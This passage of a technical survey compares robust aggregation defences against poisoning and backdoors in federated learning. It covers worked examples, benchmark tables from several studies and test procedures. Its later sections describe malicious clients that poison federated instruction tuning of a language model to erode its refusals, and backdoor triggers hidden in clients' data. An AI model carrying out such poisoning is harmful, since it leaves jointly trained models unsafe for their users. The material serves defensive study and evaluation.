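Krum compares whole updates. For each client $k$, the server finds the $M-q-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_k$ and adds up the squared distances:

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in \text{nearest}(k)} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

The server then uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. Krum needs more than $2q+2$ updates.

Suppose five clients send updates for a model with two parameters, and client 5 is malicious. With $q = 1$, Krum adds up the distances from each update to the two nearest other updates.

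| Client | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 5 | (−10, 12) | 233 + 244 = 477 |

| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest updates | (3, 2.75) |
| Average of all five | (0.4, 4.6) |
| Median | (3, 3) |
| Trimmed mean | (2.67, 3) |
| Krum | (3, 2) |

All three robust rules give results close to the honest average, and those results would not change if client 5 sent an update a hundred times as large.

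Krum gives one client all the weight, a weakness that is not visible in this example. If client 5 had sent (2.5, 2), its score would have been 0.5, the lowest of the five, and the server would have used only that update. Plain averaging would have given it a weight of one fifth.

### Multi-Krum, Bulyan, FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLAME

Multi-Krum averages the lowest-scoring updates, commonly $M-q$ of them. In the example, it averages the updates from clients 1 to 4 and recovers the honest average exactly.

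Bulyan first selects a set of updates with a rule such as Krum. For each parameter, it then averages the $M-4q$ selected values closest to their median. The standard version needs at least $4q+3$ updates, so a server that picks ten clients per round can allow for only one bad update. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, about 26% of rounds include two or more malicious clients.

FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates are too similar. An attacker's clients share a goal, so they may send similar updates, while honest clients with different data should not. The server measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. This method can work against many fake accounts, but a single malicious hospital has no accomplice sending similar updates. Two honest hospitals with similar patients could also lose influence.

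FLTrust requires the server to collect a small trusted dataset. In each round the server trains on it to produce a reference update $\Delta_0$, and gives client $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \max\big(0,\; \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big)$$

It also rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ before averaging. If the reference in the example were (3, 3), the honest clients would get weights between 0.98 and 1, and client 5 would get 0.09. The combined update would be about (2.99, 2.83).

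FLAME groups the updates by direction and discards those outside the main group. It then shortens the remaining updates to their median length and adds noise.

### Settings that can be wrong

Yue and colleagues distinguish defences that need information about the attack, such as the number of attackers, from those that don't. They warn that the second kind can still depend on hidden assumptions about how attackers behave.

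| Rule | What the operator chooses | If the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Nothing | Fails if at least half the values are bad |
| Trimmed mean | How many values to trim | Too few leaves bad values in; too many discards honest ones |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Number of bad updates | Too low, and Multi-Krum averages bad updates; too high, and a small group of similar bad updates can win |
| Bulyan | Number of bad updates | Too low leaves bad values in; too high leaves few values to average |
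| FoolsGold | How strongly to penalise similarity | Too strong silences similar honest clients; too weak lets attackers through |
| FLTrust | Trusted dataset | Clients whose data differ from it lose weight |
| FLAME | Size of the main group and amount of noise | Discards honest clients, or lowers accuracy |

Suppose client 4 in the example is also malicious and sends the same (−10, 12), but the server still trims only one value from each end. The trimmed mean becomes (−1.67, 6), far from the three remaining honest clients' average of (2.67, 2.67), while the median is still (2, 4).

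The operator also has to allow for rounds in which, by chance, malicious clients make up a larger share of the sample than of the whole pool.

### What the guarantees promise

If fewer than half the values for a parameter are bad, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean has the same property if the server trims at least as many values from each end as there are bad ones. This guarantee is strong when honest clients agree closely, but when they don't, the attacker can still move the result anywhere within a wide range.

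Krum's guarantee also depends on how closely honest clients agree. Blanchard and colleagues, who proposed the rule in 2017, proved that its expected result points broadly in the right direction if

$$\sqrt{2\left(M-q+\frac{q(M-q-2)+q^2(M-q-1)}{M-2q-2}\right)}\; S < \lVert g \rVert$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, and $S$ is the root-mean-square distance of an honest client's gradient from it. The proof assumes that all honest clients estimate the same gradient from the same data distribution.

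With ten clients and one attacker, the square root is about 4.8, so honest gradients must typically differ from the true gradient by less than about a fifth of its length. This is hard to satisfy late in training, when the true gradient is short but batches still differ randomly. However, Krum can choose an honest update even when the condition fails. It did so in the example with five clients, where the left side is about 4.6 and the right side about 4.1 if the honest average is used in place of $g$.

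These guarantees apply to the combined update and don't cover the model's behavior on triggered inputs. A malicious client that trains normally on most of its data, plus a few triggered examples, can send an update well within the range of honest clients' updates.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

Suppose client 5 is honest but has unusual patients, and its update is (9, −3). The average of all five updates is now (4.2, 1.6), but the median and Krum both give (3, 2), and would still do so if client 5 had sent (90, −30). Both rules limit the influence of this honest update as they would a malicious one, so the model learns nothing specific to client 5's patients.

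The median can also stop a model from learning patterns that appear in many clients' data. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word model, a client changes the parameters for a word only if its own data contain that word. If fewer than half the clients in a round use a word, more than half the changes to its parameters are zero, so the median is zero too. The model would learn almost nothing about rare words. This would also block many backdoors that depend on rare words, but it would make a keyboard's predictions much worse.

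Li and colleagues explain that rules such as Krum, trimmed mean, median and Bulyan rely on honest updates being similar, so they weaken when clients' data differ. Syros and colleagues measured this with a backdoor attack on handwritten characters. In their tests, 20% of clients were malicious, and each client's poisoned examples amounted to 1.25% of its clean ones. The table shows attack success rates as the data become more uneven (lower $\alpha$).

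| Rule | IID | $\alpha = 100$ | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 1.0% | 2.5% | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| FLAME | 3.3% | 3.0% | 56.8% | 13.5% |
| FoolsGold | 41.8% | 17.5% | 20.8% | 28.3% |
| Median | 97.0% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| FLTrust | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.5% | 92.5% |

Multi-Krum went from excellent to nearly useless as the data became more uneven. FoolsGold did better on all three uneven splits than on IID data, which fits its assumption that honest clients differ. FLAME's results were irregular, and each number comes from a single setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

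A low attack success rate can also mean that training failed. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 10$, FLAME reduced the attack success rate to zero, but main-task accuracy was 10%, the same as random guessing.

### How client momentum helps

Honest updates differ partly because clients train on random batches and partly because they hold different data. Client momentum reduces the random part. Each client sends a running average of its updates, which Yue and colleagues write as

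$$m_k^t = (1-\beta)\,\Delta_k^t + \beta\, m_k^{t-1}$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, the newest update makes up a tenth of the average and older ones count for less and less. If the random part of each update has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent between rounds, the running average eventually has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

This is $0.23\sigma$ at $\beta = 0.9$. When honest updates lie closer together, a bad one can't differ from them as much without standing out. With ten clients and one attacker, Krum's condition would allow the random spread of single updates to reach about 91% of the true gradient's length, up from about 21%, provided the true gradient changes slowly.

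Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) combined client momentum with centred clipping in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to a broader family of robust rules in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*.

This momentum differs from the local momentum $\mu$ in the clients' training settings, which starts from zero in every round. A running average needs clients that take part regularly. It works for hospitals, but not for a phone that takes part eight times in a training run, because the phone's older updates were computed on a model that has since changed. For phones, many small local steps can average out the same randomness within one round, as in Allouah and colleagues' theory.

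Neither method removes the differences between clients' data. A hospital with unusual data may even stand out more once the other hospitals' updates have less random variation.

### Seven defences under ten training configurations

Syros and colleagues tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 in the ten vulnerable configurations they had found. The clients' data were IID, 20% of the clients were malicious, and the server picked 25 of the 50 clients each round. The defences were the median, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold, FLTrust, FLAME, FLARE and FLIP. FLARE compares what the clients' models compute in the layer before the output. In FLIP, clients reconstruct possible triggers and train the model to resist them.

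None of the seven defenses protected the model in all ten configurations. FLAME did reasonably well in some but failed at low learning rates. Syros and colleagues explain that small steps let malicious clients add a backdoor while keeping their updates close to honest ones.

The next table gives results for one of the configurations, with a learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 64 and 2 local epochs, except for the handwriting test, which used other settings. The table also includes DROP, the defence that Syros and colleagues designed.

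| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy, no attack | CIFAR-10 attack success, 1.25% poisoned | CIFAR-10 attack success, 5% poisoned | Handwriting attack success, 1.25% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 85.5% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Median | 87.1% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 85.7% | 86.0% | 98.6% | 78.8% |
| FoolsGold | 83.6% | 83.0% | 94.3% | 77.0% |
| FLTrust | 87.7% | 90.4% | 98.1% | 97.0% |
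| FLAME | 85.1% | 88.7% | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| FLARE | 85.3% | 92.5% | 3.5% | 96.0% |
| FLIP | 81.3% | 53.4% | 48.8% | 46.5% |
| DROP | 76.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

With 1.25% poisoned data on CIFAR-10, the backdoor had a higher success rate against five of the defences than against plain averaging. However, Syros and colleagues report success rates of both 93.9% and 85.5% for the same configuration without a defence. Differences of several percentage points may therefore be due to chance, so the result doesn't prove that those five defences help the attacker.

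FLARE failed when 1.25% of the data was poisoned but almost eliminated the backdoor when 5% was. More poisoned examples make an update more unusual and therefore easier to detect. An operator who tests a defence only against heavily poisoned data could greatly overestimate how well it works.

The results may also depend on when training stops. Over 200 rounds, the attack success rate under FLIP and FLAME fluctuated widely, so a low rate measured in a single round could be due to chance.

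### DROP

In the first of DROP's three stages, the server divides the clients' models into two groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, and treats the smaller group as suspicious. In the example with five clients, client 5 would be alone in the smaller group.

The server then updates a penalty score for each client. The score rises by a fixed amount when the client is in the suspicious group and otherwise falls, but never below zero. Only clients with a score of zero contribute to the new model. The penalty score is meant to handle rounds in which malicious clients outnumber honest ones. Syros and colleagues estimate that this happens in about a third of rounds when the server picks 20 clients and 40% of all clients are malicious. The binomial distribution they use gives about 13%, so the problem is real but less common than they claim.

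In the last stage, called distillation, the server trains a clean copy of the model to match the average outputs of the accepted clients' models on synthetic images. Those images are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy can learn the main task without learning the backdoor. To start generating images, the server needs some clean examples, usually no more than the number a single client holds.

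Across the ten configurations, the backdoor's average success rate was 1.93%, but main-task accuracy averaged about 73%, compared with 86% without a defence. In one configuration it fell from 83.0% to 62.6%. The defence also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks, as the table shows for CIFAR-10. On handwriting, DROP barely reduced accuracy.

DROPlet, a lighter version of DROP, leaves out distillation and keeps accuracy close to that of plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.1% when 2.5% of the data were poisoned, but at 1.25% the backdoor still succeeded 91.3% of the time. Distillation therefore provides DROP's protection against the least conspicuous attacks, but also takes up most of its running time. One run with uneven data took about 30 minutes with DROPlet, two hours with DROP, and up to 57 hours with FLIP.

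Uneven data remain a serious problem for DROP. On handwriting data, the attack success rate rose from 0.8% with IID data to 16.5% at $\alpha = 1$. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 1.3% to 80.6% at $\alpha = 100$ and to 88.7% at $\alpha = 1$.

The jump at $\alpha = 100$ is surprising because the data there are hardly uneven. Each of the 50 clients has about 100 images of every class, with a standard deviation of about 10, and an ordinary random split would produce nearly the same variation. The result with IID data may therefore be fragile, or the outcome may vary a lot between runs. An operator shouldn't rely on the 1.93% average without repeating the test on several splits.

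DROP also always splits clients into two groups, so it treats some as suspicious even when all are honest. A hospital with unusual patients could be put in the smaller group every round and never contribute to the model.

### Robust rules with well-tuned training

Lachnit and Karame tested Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FoolsGold with their recommended settings for honest clients. In their tests, 10% of clients were malicious and the data were non-IID. The table shows attack success rates when the attacker tunes all its settings together. The last row gives the range of main-task accuracy during the four attacks.

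| Attack | No defence | Krum | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 85.3% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 86.6% | 72.8% |
| Chameleon | 12.3% | 19.6% | 15.1% | 27.3% | 11.6% |
| DarkFed | 16.7% | 10.7% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| FCBA | 3.4% | 12.1% | 27.2% | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Main-task accuracy | 12–85% | 55–62% | 62–84% | 81–82% | 85–86% |

The attacks' average success rate was 29.4% without a defence and 29.5% with one. Lachnit and Karame conclude that well-tuned training can serve as a defence by itself or together with FoolsGold. The averages are misleading, though, because FCBA's 3.4% comes from a model that the attack had broken. Without FCBA, the average is 38.1% with no defence and 33.3% with one. Most of that difference comes from A3FL, which still succeeded more than half the time against every rule.

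After the attacks ended, models trained with Krum reached only about 65% accuracy, compared with about 87% for FoolsGold. Krum uses one client's update per round and discards the rest, so the model follows that client's data. Ten local epochs probably make this worse, because each update then fits its client's data more closely.

The rules were more useful for preserving the model's accuracy than for stopping backdoors. When the attacker chose each setting separately to maximise backdoor success, DarkFed and FCBA reduced accuracy to 11–12% on a server without a defence. Only Bulyan kept it above 80% against both attacks. Bulyan also cut the same attacker's backdoor success rate with A3FL from 81.9% to 29.6%, but it didn't help against A3FL when the attacker tuned all the settings together.

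### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Syros and colleagues argue for a defence that works whatever the training settings, while Lachnit and Karame argue that good settings can make a defence unnecessary. Their measurements conflict less than their advice, since both found that the same kinds of settings help backdoors and that some robust aggregation rules failed against strong attacks.

They also tested very different situations. Syros and colleagues deliberately chose configurations in which their backdoor worked, and Lachnit and Karame's recommended configuration isn't among them. With 20% malicious clients and 25 clients per round, Syros and colleagues' server received an average of five malicious updates per round, while Lachnit and Karame's received an average of one in ten.

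Chameleon is the only attack that both groups used. It had a 100% success rate without a defence in Syros and colleagues' tests, but only 12.3% with Lachnit and Karame's recommended settings. The settings may explain much of this gap, but so may differences in the share of malicious clients, the data, the networks and the attacker's tuning. Testing the recommended settings against 20% malicious clients would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement, but neither group did this.

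If an operator can control the clients' settings, the evidence supports tuning those settings first and then checking whether a robust aggregation rule adds protection. A robust rule is more important when some clients can't use the recommended settings, or when one bad update could ruin the model.

### A defence from 2026 and what platforms offer

Newer defences try to avoid assuming a fixed number of attackers. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious clients that behave honestly in some rounds and send bad updates in others. A method that always splits updates into two groups discards honest updates when nobody attacks in a round, and may keep the wrong group when attackers are a majority.

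EnCAgg requires the server to know at least two honest clients. The server reduces each update to two numbers, which give its position along the directions in which the updates differ most, and uses the distance between known honest clients to decide how close two updates must be to belong to the same group. It then generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group and groups the updates again with these points included. The points can connect an unusual honest client to the others, so that the server keeps its update. The server averages only the real updates in the honest group.

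Zhang and colleagues report that EnCAgg achieved better accuracy than earlier methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and news recommendation, whether the share of malicious clients was low or high. Their threat model covers untargeted model poisoning and excludes changes to the training data, so these results don't show that EnCAgg stops backdoors. The server also reduces millions of parameters to two numbers, which could hide a backdoor. Requiring two known honest clients is also a strong assumption. A group of hospitals could meet it by having the operator run two clients on data it has checked, but that data would need to resemble the hospitals' data.

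Few operators can switch on a robust rule without writing their own code. Of the 14 platforms Chen and colleagues compared, IBM FL lists Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower list Krum and Bulyan. Chen and colleagues attribute the low adoption to complexity, computing overhead and the need for extra infrastructure. Lost accuracy may be another reason, since Krum, the only rule all three platforms list, had the lowest accuracy after the attacks in Lachnit and Karame's tests.

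IBM FL and Flower also list secure aggregation, but an operator can't simply use it with Krum, because Krum needs the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. The operator would have to give up one of them or run Krum on sums of updates from small groups of clients.

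## Testing a system's resistance, and how far results carry over

Published success rates come from other models, data and training settings, so an operator needs to test its own system in simulation before deployment.

### A test procedure

1. Write down the threat model, including the malicious share, how the server picks clients and how long the attacker stays.
2. Tune the system for main-task accuracy with no attacker and no defence. The result is the baseline for measuring what a defence costs.
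3. Choose several attacks that work in different ways. If the threat model includes untargeted attacks, at least one should aim to lower accuracy.
4. Train the system under each candidate configuration, first without an attacker and then with each attack.
5. Let the attacker re-tune its own settings against the most promising configurations.
6. Repeat these runs with several random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices.
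7. Report main-task accuracy, attack success rate and backdoor lifespan together. Give the first two separately for the rounds during and after the attack.

For the third step, an operator can choose the most recent attacks, as Lachnit and Karame did. Choosing by date, before seeing any results, keeps the operator from picking attacks that its system happens to resist. The operator should also add an attack designed for the defence it uses.

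Lachnit and Karame also fixed all their random seeds. This lets others repeat a run exactly, but it doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. A new seed can change how the data are divided, which clients are malicious and which clients the server picks. Syros and colleagues report two success rates for the same configuration, 93.9% and 85.5%, which suggests a standard deviation between runs of about 6 points. If that rough estimate is right, an operator comparing two configurations would need about 12 runs of each for a 5-point difference to exceed twice its standard error.

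A search the size of Lachnit and Karame's takes 24 × 4 × 5 = 480 runs per seed. If the operator uses five seeds and the attacker tries 20 settings in each case, the total rises to 48,000 runs.

Testing in stages takes far fewer runs. An operator could do the 480 runs once and keep the three best configurations. Letting the attacker try 20 settings against each of these takes 3 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 runs. Repeating the attacker's best result in each of the 60 cases with four more seeds adds 240, for a total of 1,920. The operator may discard a good configuration by chance in the first stage, so it is worth running configurations with similar results on a second seed before dropping any.

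If the attacks start late in training, runs that differ only in the attack can also share the earlier rounds. Suppose each run has 1,000 rounds before the attack, 100 during it and 1,000 afterwards. The operator can train each combination of configuration and aggregation rule once, save the model at round 1,000 and start all four attacks from there. This reduces the total for the 480 runs from about 1.01 million rounds to 648,000, and the operator can also use the saved models to measure accuracy without an attacker.

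### Scores from the last round

Many papers report a backdoor's success rate only after the last round. Random selection may leave malicious clients out of that round, so the reported rate depends partly on chance.

Chen and colleagues instead average the success rate over the last 10% of rounds and measure how much it fluctuates. If training lasts $T$ rounds, $W = T/10$, and $s_t$ is the success rate after round $t$, the two measures are

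$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=T-W+1}^{T} s_t, \qquad \sigma_s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=T-W+1}^{T} (s_t - \bar{s})^2}$$

They call these backdoor specificity accuracy and backdoor specificity variance, although the second is a standard deviation. Their formula includes one round too many, so a backdoor that always worked would score 102% in a run of 500 rounds. They calculate the same two measures for main-task accuracy. For untargeted attacks, they use the drop in accuracy compared with a run without poisoning.

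The table shows invented success rates for one attack on two configurations, over the last ten of 100 rounds.

| Round | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 20% | 30% | 15% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 35% | 90% | 33% | 20 points |
| Configuration B | 70% | 72% | 68% | 71% | 69% | 70% | 73% | 67% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 2 points |

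An operator who looked only at round 100 would choose B, although the backdoor was on average less than half as successful in A.

The last round still matters if the operator deploys that model, because A's users would then get a model whose backdoor works 90% of the time. The average better predicts what another run would produce. Reporting the highest value alongside the average would show the risk of a bad final round.

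If the attacker leaves before the last 10% of rounds, these measures show how well the backdoor survived, not how well it worked during the attack. An operator can distinguish the two by calculating the measures separately for the rounds during and after the attack.

### Fixed participation by the attacker

Having malicious clients participate on a fixed schedule can make an attack look stronger than the threat model allows. In the paper that introduced Chameleon, one of the ten clients in each round was malicious, for a total of 230 malicious updates over 230 rounds. If 1% of all clients were malicious and the server picked ten at random each round, it would receive an average of 23 over the same period. An operator who expects 1% of clients to be malicious therefore can't use the published success rate.

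### Chen and colleagues' experiment

Chen and colleagues tested backdoor attacks with 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of clients malicious. The server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round and used FedAvg with no defence. Clients trained for 5 local epochs with a batch size of 64. The experiment is unusual in covering text and tabular data as well as images.

| Dataset | Content | Model | Rounds | Learning rate |
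|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | ResNet18 | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters | ResNet18 | 2,000 | 0.001 |
| AG News | News articles | TinyBERT | 500 | 0.0001 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | TinyBERT | 500 | 0.0001 |
| Purchase100 | Shopping records | Simple neural network | 500 | 0.01 |
| Texas100 | Hospital records | Simple neural network | 500 | 0.01 |

The experiments used six attacks on the image data and, on the other data, the four of these that also work there. Each attack was tested in two settings. In the "ideal" setting, the data were IID and all devices and connections were equally good. In the "practical" setting, the data had a mild skew ($\alpha = 0.9$), slower devices trained for fewer epochs, and clients with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates. FEMNIST kept its natural division by writer in both settings.

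Chen and colleagues present the results as charts, without a table of exact values. In the ideal setting, several attacks had average success rates close to 100% on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended much more on the attack and the data:

- On Texas100, an attack with rare natural inputs (EdgeCase) worked at every malicious share, while the other three had much lower success rates.
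- On Purchase100, a distributed trigger (DBA) reached a high success rate at one malicious share, but main-task accuracy collapsed at the same point. Model replacement hardly worked at all.
- On CIFAR-10, IMDB and AG News, several attacks still had high success rates.

Success rates also fluctuated strongly between rounds on both image datasets and both sets of records. A higher malicious share didn't always make an attack more successful, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger attacks aren't necessarily stronger. But they don't report repeating the runs, and chance differences between runs could produce the same pattern.

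They also attribute the weaker results in the practical setting partly to random participation and small malicious shares. But the two settings, as they define them, differ only in the clients' data, devices and connections, so the experiment can't show how much random participation weakens an attack. The differences between devices may also have been small. On a scale where 0 is the best device and 1 the worst, the average would be about 0.08 if their parameter is a standard deviation, or 0.25 if it is a variance.

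The poor result for model replacement calls for similar caution. Chen and colleagues say their attackers don't enlarge updates, which would remove the attack's main mechanism, but they don't specify the scaling factors they used.

Their 2026 preprint is also unfinished. It still contains a drafting question about why they selected these attacks, and it omits the results for untargeted attacks. They leave the triggers, target labels and share of poisoned examples for a later release, so other researchers can't yet repeat the experiment exactly. The preprint's best-supported finding is that an attack's success rate on one kind of data is a poor guide to its success rate on another.

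### Easy datasets and weak attacks

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common weaknesses in their tests.

| Finding in the survey | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| About 30% rely on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits | Attacks do little damage to such an easy task, even with a weak defence |
| About 50% use IID data | Bad updates stand out more when honest ones are similar |
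| About 40% use FedSGD | Slow training gives the attacker more rounds |
| Only 24% test systems with many devices | Some defences need clients that take part regularly |
| About 40% use simple attacks | A stronger attack may defeat the defence |
| Only 4% report results for individual clients | A good average can hide clients for whom the model works badly |

One study repeated tests of three defences under untargeted attacks, mostly with 20% malicious clients. With the trimmed mean and FedAvg, an attack lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. Testing on MNIST alone would therefore have made the trimmed mean seem almost fully resistant.

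Uneven data had a similar effect on Fashion-MNIST, the collection of clothing pictures. Without an attack, changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered accuracy only from 88% to 86%. With an attack, the same change lowered it from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack reduced it to 51% at $\alpha = 0.1$. An operator therefore can't tell from a test without attackers how much uneven data will weaken a defence.

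Khan and colleagues also tested FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose real updates don't match. It found every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, where honest clients' updates differ more from one another. When they designed an attack specifically for FLDetector, some malicious clients escaped detection in all but one case they tried.

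Small simulations can also overstate the danger. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, using more than 300,000 users as clients and 50 per round. An untargeted attack had a large effect when 20% of clients were malicious, but no effect, even on plain averaging, when the share was small. The paper gives the threshold as 5% in one sentence and 2% in another. Khan and colleagues note, however, that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured some damage on other datasets with only 0.01% malicious clients. The Stack Overflow result doesn't cover backdoors, and it may not apply to FedAvg because the server used Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

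A test should also compare the defence with a simple alternative. FedRecover repairs a poisoned model after training by estimating what honest clients' updates would have been, and requests real updates only in some rounds. In one test, it reached about 76% accuracy with 40 rounds' worth of real updates, while retraining from scratch for 40 rounds with only honest clients reached about 80%. FedRecover also had to store every client's earlier updates, which took about 200 GB for a small model on MNIST.

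### Defences compared under different training settings

A defence can appear effective because its inventors also improved the training settings. The original tests of FedRecover used FedSGD for 2,000 rounds on MNIST, and an attack lowered accuracy by 15 points, from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg with well-chosen settings and reached 98% in 50 rounds. The same attack lowered that accuracy by only 2 points, to 96%, which left much less damage for a defence to repair.

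The same problem affects backdoors. Lachnit and Karame repeated the original A3FL test with one change, keeping the honest clients' learning rate constant at 0.02 instead of lowering it to 0.002 for the attack. The backdoor's success rate after the attack fell by about 42% and its lifespan by up to 79%, while main-task accuracy fell by up to 9.7%. If researchers had made this change while introducing a new defence, they could easily have credited the defence with the improvement.

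To compare defences fairly, the operator first runs the undefended system and every defence with the same training settings. The operator then tunes each of them separately, with the same number of trials, because a defence may work best with settings that don't suit plain averaging.

The attack's code needs checking too. Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's official code allowed pixel values that no valid image could have, and that the attack became much weaker once they corrected this.

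### From one image model to another

Lachnit and Karame's main experiments used ResNet20, but they also tested FCBA on two other image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and VGG17. In both, higher learning rates for honest clients lowered the attack success rate as long as the attacker's learning rate was no more than five times theirs.

The direction of the effects carried over better than their size. VGG17 has about 74 times as many parameters as ResNet20, and backdoors lasted much longer in it than in ResNet20 when honest clients used a learning rate of 0.05. Lachnit and Karame suggest that a larger model has more capacity to learn the main task and the backdoor together. The difference shrank at higher learning rates. An operator with a large image model can therefore expect higher learning rates to help, but has to measure how much they help.

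### Poisoning a language model's instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on requests and good answers so that it learns to follow instructions. In the federated version, several organisations do this together without pooling their examples. Training every parameter would be expensive, so clients usually leave the original model unchanged and train a small addition to it, called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$:

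$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

$W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. The scaling factor $a$ is fixed. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a rank of 32, the adapter has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Clients send only $A$ and $B$ to the server, which averages them.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, studied an attack without a trigger. Malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, which makes the shared model less likely to refuse such requests from anyone. The experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 for 100 rounds. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the server picked three clients per round.

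The table shows results for one pair of honest and malicious datasets. Ye and colleagues measured safety as the share of harmful requests that got safe answers, once with a rule that searches for certain phrases and once with a language model as judge.

| Method | Safe answers, phrase rule | Safe answers, model as judge | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.9% | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 49.8% | 26.0% | 4.14 |
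| Attack, median | 48.7% | 23.9% | 3.88 |
| Attack, Krum | 55.4% | 27.9% | 4.16 |
| Attack, FoolsGold | 46.9% | 25.0% | 3.95 |
| Attack, then extra safety training | 77.3% | 84.2% | 4.23 |

The attack greatly reduced safety while the helpfulness score barely changed, so an operator who tracked only helpfulness would have missed it. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer requests in detail, so their updates look alike and rules that compare updates can't separate them.

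The test was especially hard for Krum, because with three updates per round its guarantee doesn't cover even one malicious client. Malicious clients would also form a majority in about 18% of rounds, which defeats the median. But Krum did little better in larger systems with the same share of malicious clients. With 100 clients, the judge rated 14.0% of answers safe under Krum and 9.4% under plain averaging.

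Ye and colleagues say that existing defences improved safety by at most 4 points, but their own results include larger gains. For example, DnC, a defence that looks for the direction in which updates differ most, raised safety from 30.6% to 45.6% as measured by the phrase rule. This was still far below the 79.0% the model reached without an attack.

The extra safety training in the last row happens on the server after the final round. Another language model generates harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones, and the server trains the shared model on 1,000 of these examples for 500 steps. This works well here because the server's operator knows which behaviour to restore. It would probably work less well against a backdoor, because the operator wouldn't know which trigger to include in the examples.

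### Poisoned examples held by honest clients

Organisations often collect training examples from their users or from public sources, so an honest client can hold poisoned data without knowing it. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this case with ten honest clients whose data were IID. The shared model began to show a backdoor when about 2% of each client's examples were poisoned, and the effect was strong at about 10%.

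Robust aggregation can do little in this case because every client's update contains some of the same poison. Removing individual poisoned examples is more promising. Zhao and colleagues first tried GraCeFul, a method designed for centralised training. It calculates the gradient of each example, extracts the gradient's broad patterns with a mathematical transform, and groups similar examples. Examples that train the same backdoor into the model tend to form their own group.

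GraCeFul often failed when each client ran it alone on data with 10% poisoned examples. The table shows results for two language models and two kinds of trigger on WebQA, a question-answering dataset.

| Model and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, GraCeFul | Poisoned examples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BadNets | 99.8% | 86.3% | 48.8% |
| Llama, AddSent | 98.9% | 91.7% | 47.4% |
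| Vicuna, BadNets | 95.9% | 40.5% | 65.9% |
| Vicuna, AddSent | 91.2% | 22.0% | 79.1% |

Zhao and colleagues blame the small number of examples at each client, which makes the groups hard to tell apart. In their method, ProtegoFed, each client sends the server the centre of its main group, and the server groups these centres to help the clients identify poisoned examples. They report that it found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples on four datasets and reduced the attack success rate to almost zero.

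ProtegoFed depends on clients that want to remove the poison. A malicious client could skip the check, so Zhao and colleagues recommend combining ProtegoFed with a defence against malicious clients. An operator also has to consider what the group centres might reveal about a client's data.

### Whether the advice on settings applies to language models

There is still no direct evidence that a higher learning rate, more local steps or a different adapter rank weakens a backdoor in federated instruction tuning. Lachnit and Karame experimented only on image classification. Ye and colleagues kept the adapter rank at 32 and the number of local steps at 10 in their main experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested when a backdoor appears by varying how much data is poisoned and how many clients hold it, but they did not vary the training settings.

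The general reasoning may still apply, since honest training also changes the parameters of an adapter that contains a backdoor. But an operator can't copy the recommended values.

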